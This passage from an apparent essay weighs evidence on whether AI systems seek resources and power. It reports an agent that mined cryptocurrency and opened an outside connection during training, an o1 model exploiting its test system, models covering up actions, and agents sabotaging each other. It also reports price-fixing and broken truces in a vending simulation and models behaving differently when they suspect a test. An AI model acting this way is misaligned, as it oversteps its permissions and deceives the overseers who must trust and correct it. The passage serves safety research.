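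Being able to make rules doesn't necessarily help. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managing a fishery could propose laws, punish overfishing and expel members. They proposed laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. More time to reason helped somewhat. The agents sacrificed themselves as well as each other, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent drive to survive.

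### Incidents outside planned tests

The clearest report of an AI taking resources for no purpose connected with its task comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on a programming agent called ROME, says that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers on which the agent was training. The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the alerts recurred over several runs, while the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted processors from its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone get around the company's defences.

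Nobody had asked for this, and the tasks didn't require it. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. This describes when the behaviour arose better than it explains why. Persistence is a poor explanation unless mining raised the agent's score. The model may have learned a drive to acquire resources, but it may also have been imitating people. Criminals often hijack servers to mine cryptocurrency, and the code and technical writing in the model's training data probably included examples of how they do it.

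One way to find out would be to run the same tasks many times with the model from before reinforcement learning. If that model also mined, the behavior probably came from its earlier training. The evidence of a drive would be much stronger if the agent had tried to spend the proceeds, or had mined more when there was something it could buy.

In most other incidents, the AI was trying to finish its job. In 2024, for example, OpenAI was testing an early version of its o1 model on a hacking exercise, but the computer that the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the target and had that copy output the answer. Yudkowsky, who cites this episode in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that training AIs on hard problems makes them tenacious in this way. The episode is evidence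 of tenacity, but not of a general drive to acquire computers, because o1 took control of one extra program and used it for the exercise.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported something similar about a much more capable model. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the developer's own account of its safety tests, says that in the most worrying incidents, which were rare, the model generally took reckless, excessive measures to complete a difficult task a user had set. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model also seemed to cover up what they had done.

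Persistence can also lead to conflict between AIs that want nothing from each other, so the war between AIs that Christiano fears doesn't seem to require greed on either side. In an Anthropic experiment described in the newsletter LobsterBlog, three copies of a Claude model each had to convert a program to a different programming language, and none knew that the others existed. When their work collided, they treated the interference as hostile. They locked each other out of accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* reports that newer models such as Mythos settled the conflict by negotiation in 98% of cases, but that the systems still tended to attack first.

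### Saying and doing

Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o about curing cancer is a kind of null result, because the model rejected a harmful interpretation of its goal. Thorstad also asked it about the game in which an earlier AI had learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. GPT-4o refused to collect keys instead of opening chests, and explained that the game gives no points for keys.

But GPT-4o also killed its neighbour in five out of six Sugarscape trials. A model might reasonably treat killing a simulated agent differently from giving people tumours. Still, GPT-4o's answers in a conversation would have been a poor guide to its choices in the simulation.

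A business simulation allows a more direct comparison of what models say and what they do. The testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 noted that fixing prices might break American competition law, but later moved towards fixing them anyway. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

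The task here was to make money, so the result is weak evidence about whether Opus 5 would seek money unprompted. It does show that a model can recognise a limit and then ignore it. There is also no steady trend from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, an improvement in Opus 4.8 and a partial return to the earlier behaviour in Claude Fable 5.

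Some benchmarks measure only what models write. The best known is InstrumentalEval, from the 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. Its 76 prompts cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception. None of these is itself resource acquisition, though hacking and self-copying could give an AI access to more computers.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these prompts to test one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. The share of worrying responses started at 25%, rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning and then fell to 12% by the end. If rewarding a model for correct answers taught it to pursue instrumental goals, the share should have kept rising.

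The fall is evidence against a simple link between reinforcement learning and power-seeking, but the exact figures are unreliable. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at the peak, hardly better than a coin toss, and on 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. If the model learned to reason at greater length, more of its later responses would have been cut off before it reached a decision, which alone could have lowered the rate.

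### From present systems to a superintelligence

A small test can miss behaviour that is rare but still matters. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each took no shortcuts in 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*. If those runs were a fair sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.8%. At that rate, a million similar tasks a day would lead to about 18,000 shortcuts a day.

The tests also give an AI little reason to accumulate resources. The jobs in *SysAdmin* lasted at most 25 steps each, and an agent doesn't need extra computing power to set up one user account. The theorems about seeking power apply most strongly to patient agents with many options, and no one has yet tested an AI that plans over decades. The low rates still count against the idea that any capable AI will take whatever resources it can.

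Long-term goals seem to make a large difference to how current AI systems behave. *SchemeArena* (2026) found that adding an explicit long-term goal to agents' instructions sharply increased how often they pursued a goal covertly, to between 74% and 81% in the four models tested. Those models mostly needed someone to supply the goal, but a superintelligence might have long-term goals of its own or infer them from much weaker hints.

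A more capable AI would also be better at noticing tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 transcripts in which a model clearly suspected it was being tested, and in one of their runs Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that breaking the policy would make it fail an alignment test. Models may also have suspicions they don't write down. An AI that wanted to seize resources but knew people could still stop it would have a good reason to behave just like an AI that didn't want them.

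Alarming results don't carry over directly to a superintelligence either. Adding one sentence to the prompt can greatly change how a model behaves, and newer models handled the conflict between coding agents much better than older models did. Developers can train models to avoid the failures they find, but the models may learn to avoid them only in situations that resemble the tests.

A better experiment would give one model several unrelated long-term goals, such as proving theorems, running a library and breeding roses, and let it save computing time or money from one task to the next. The goals would have a natural limit in some runs but not in others. If the model stockpiled resources for every goal, even after it had enough and regardless of how the instructions were worded, that would be good evidence of a learned drive. If it stockpiled only for goals without a limit, the results would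 support the theory that how many resources an AI seeks depends on whether its goal can be satisfied.
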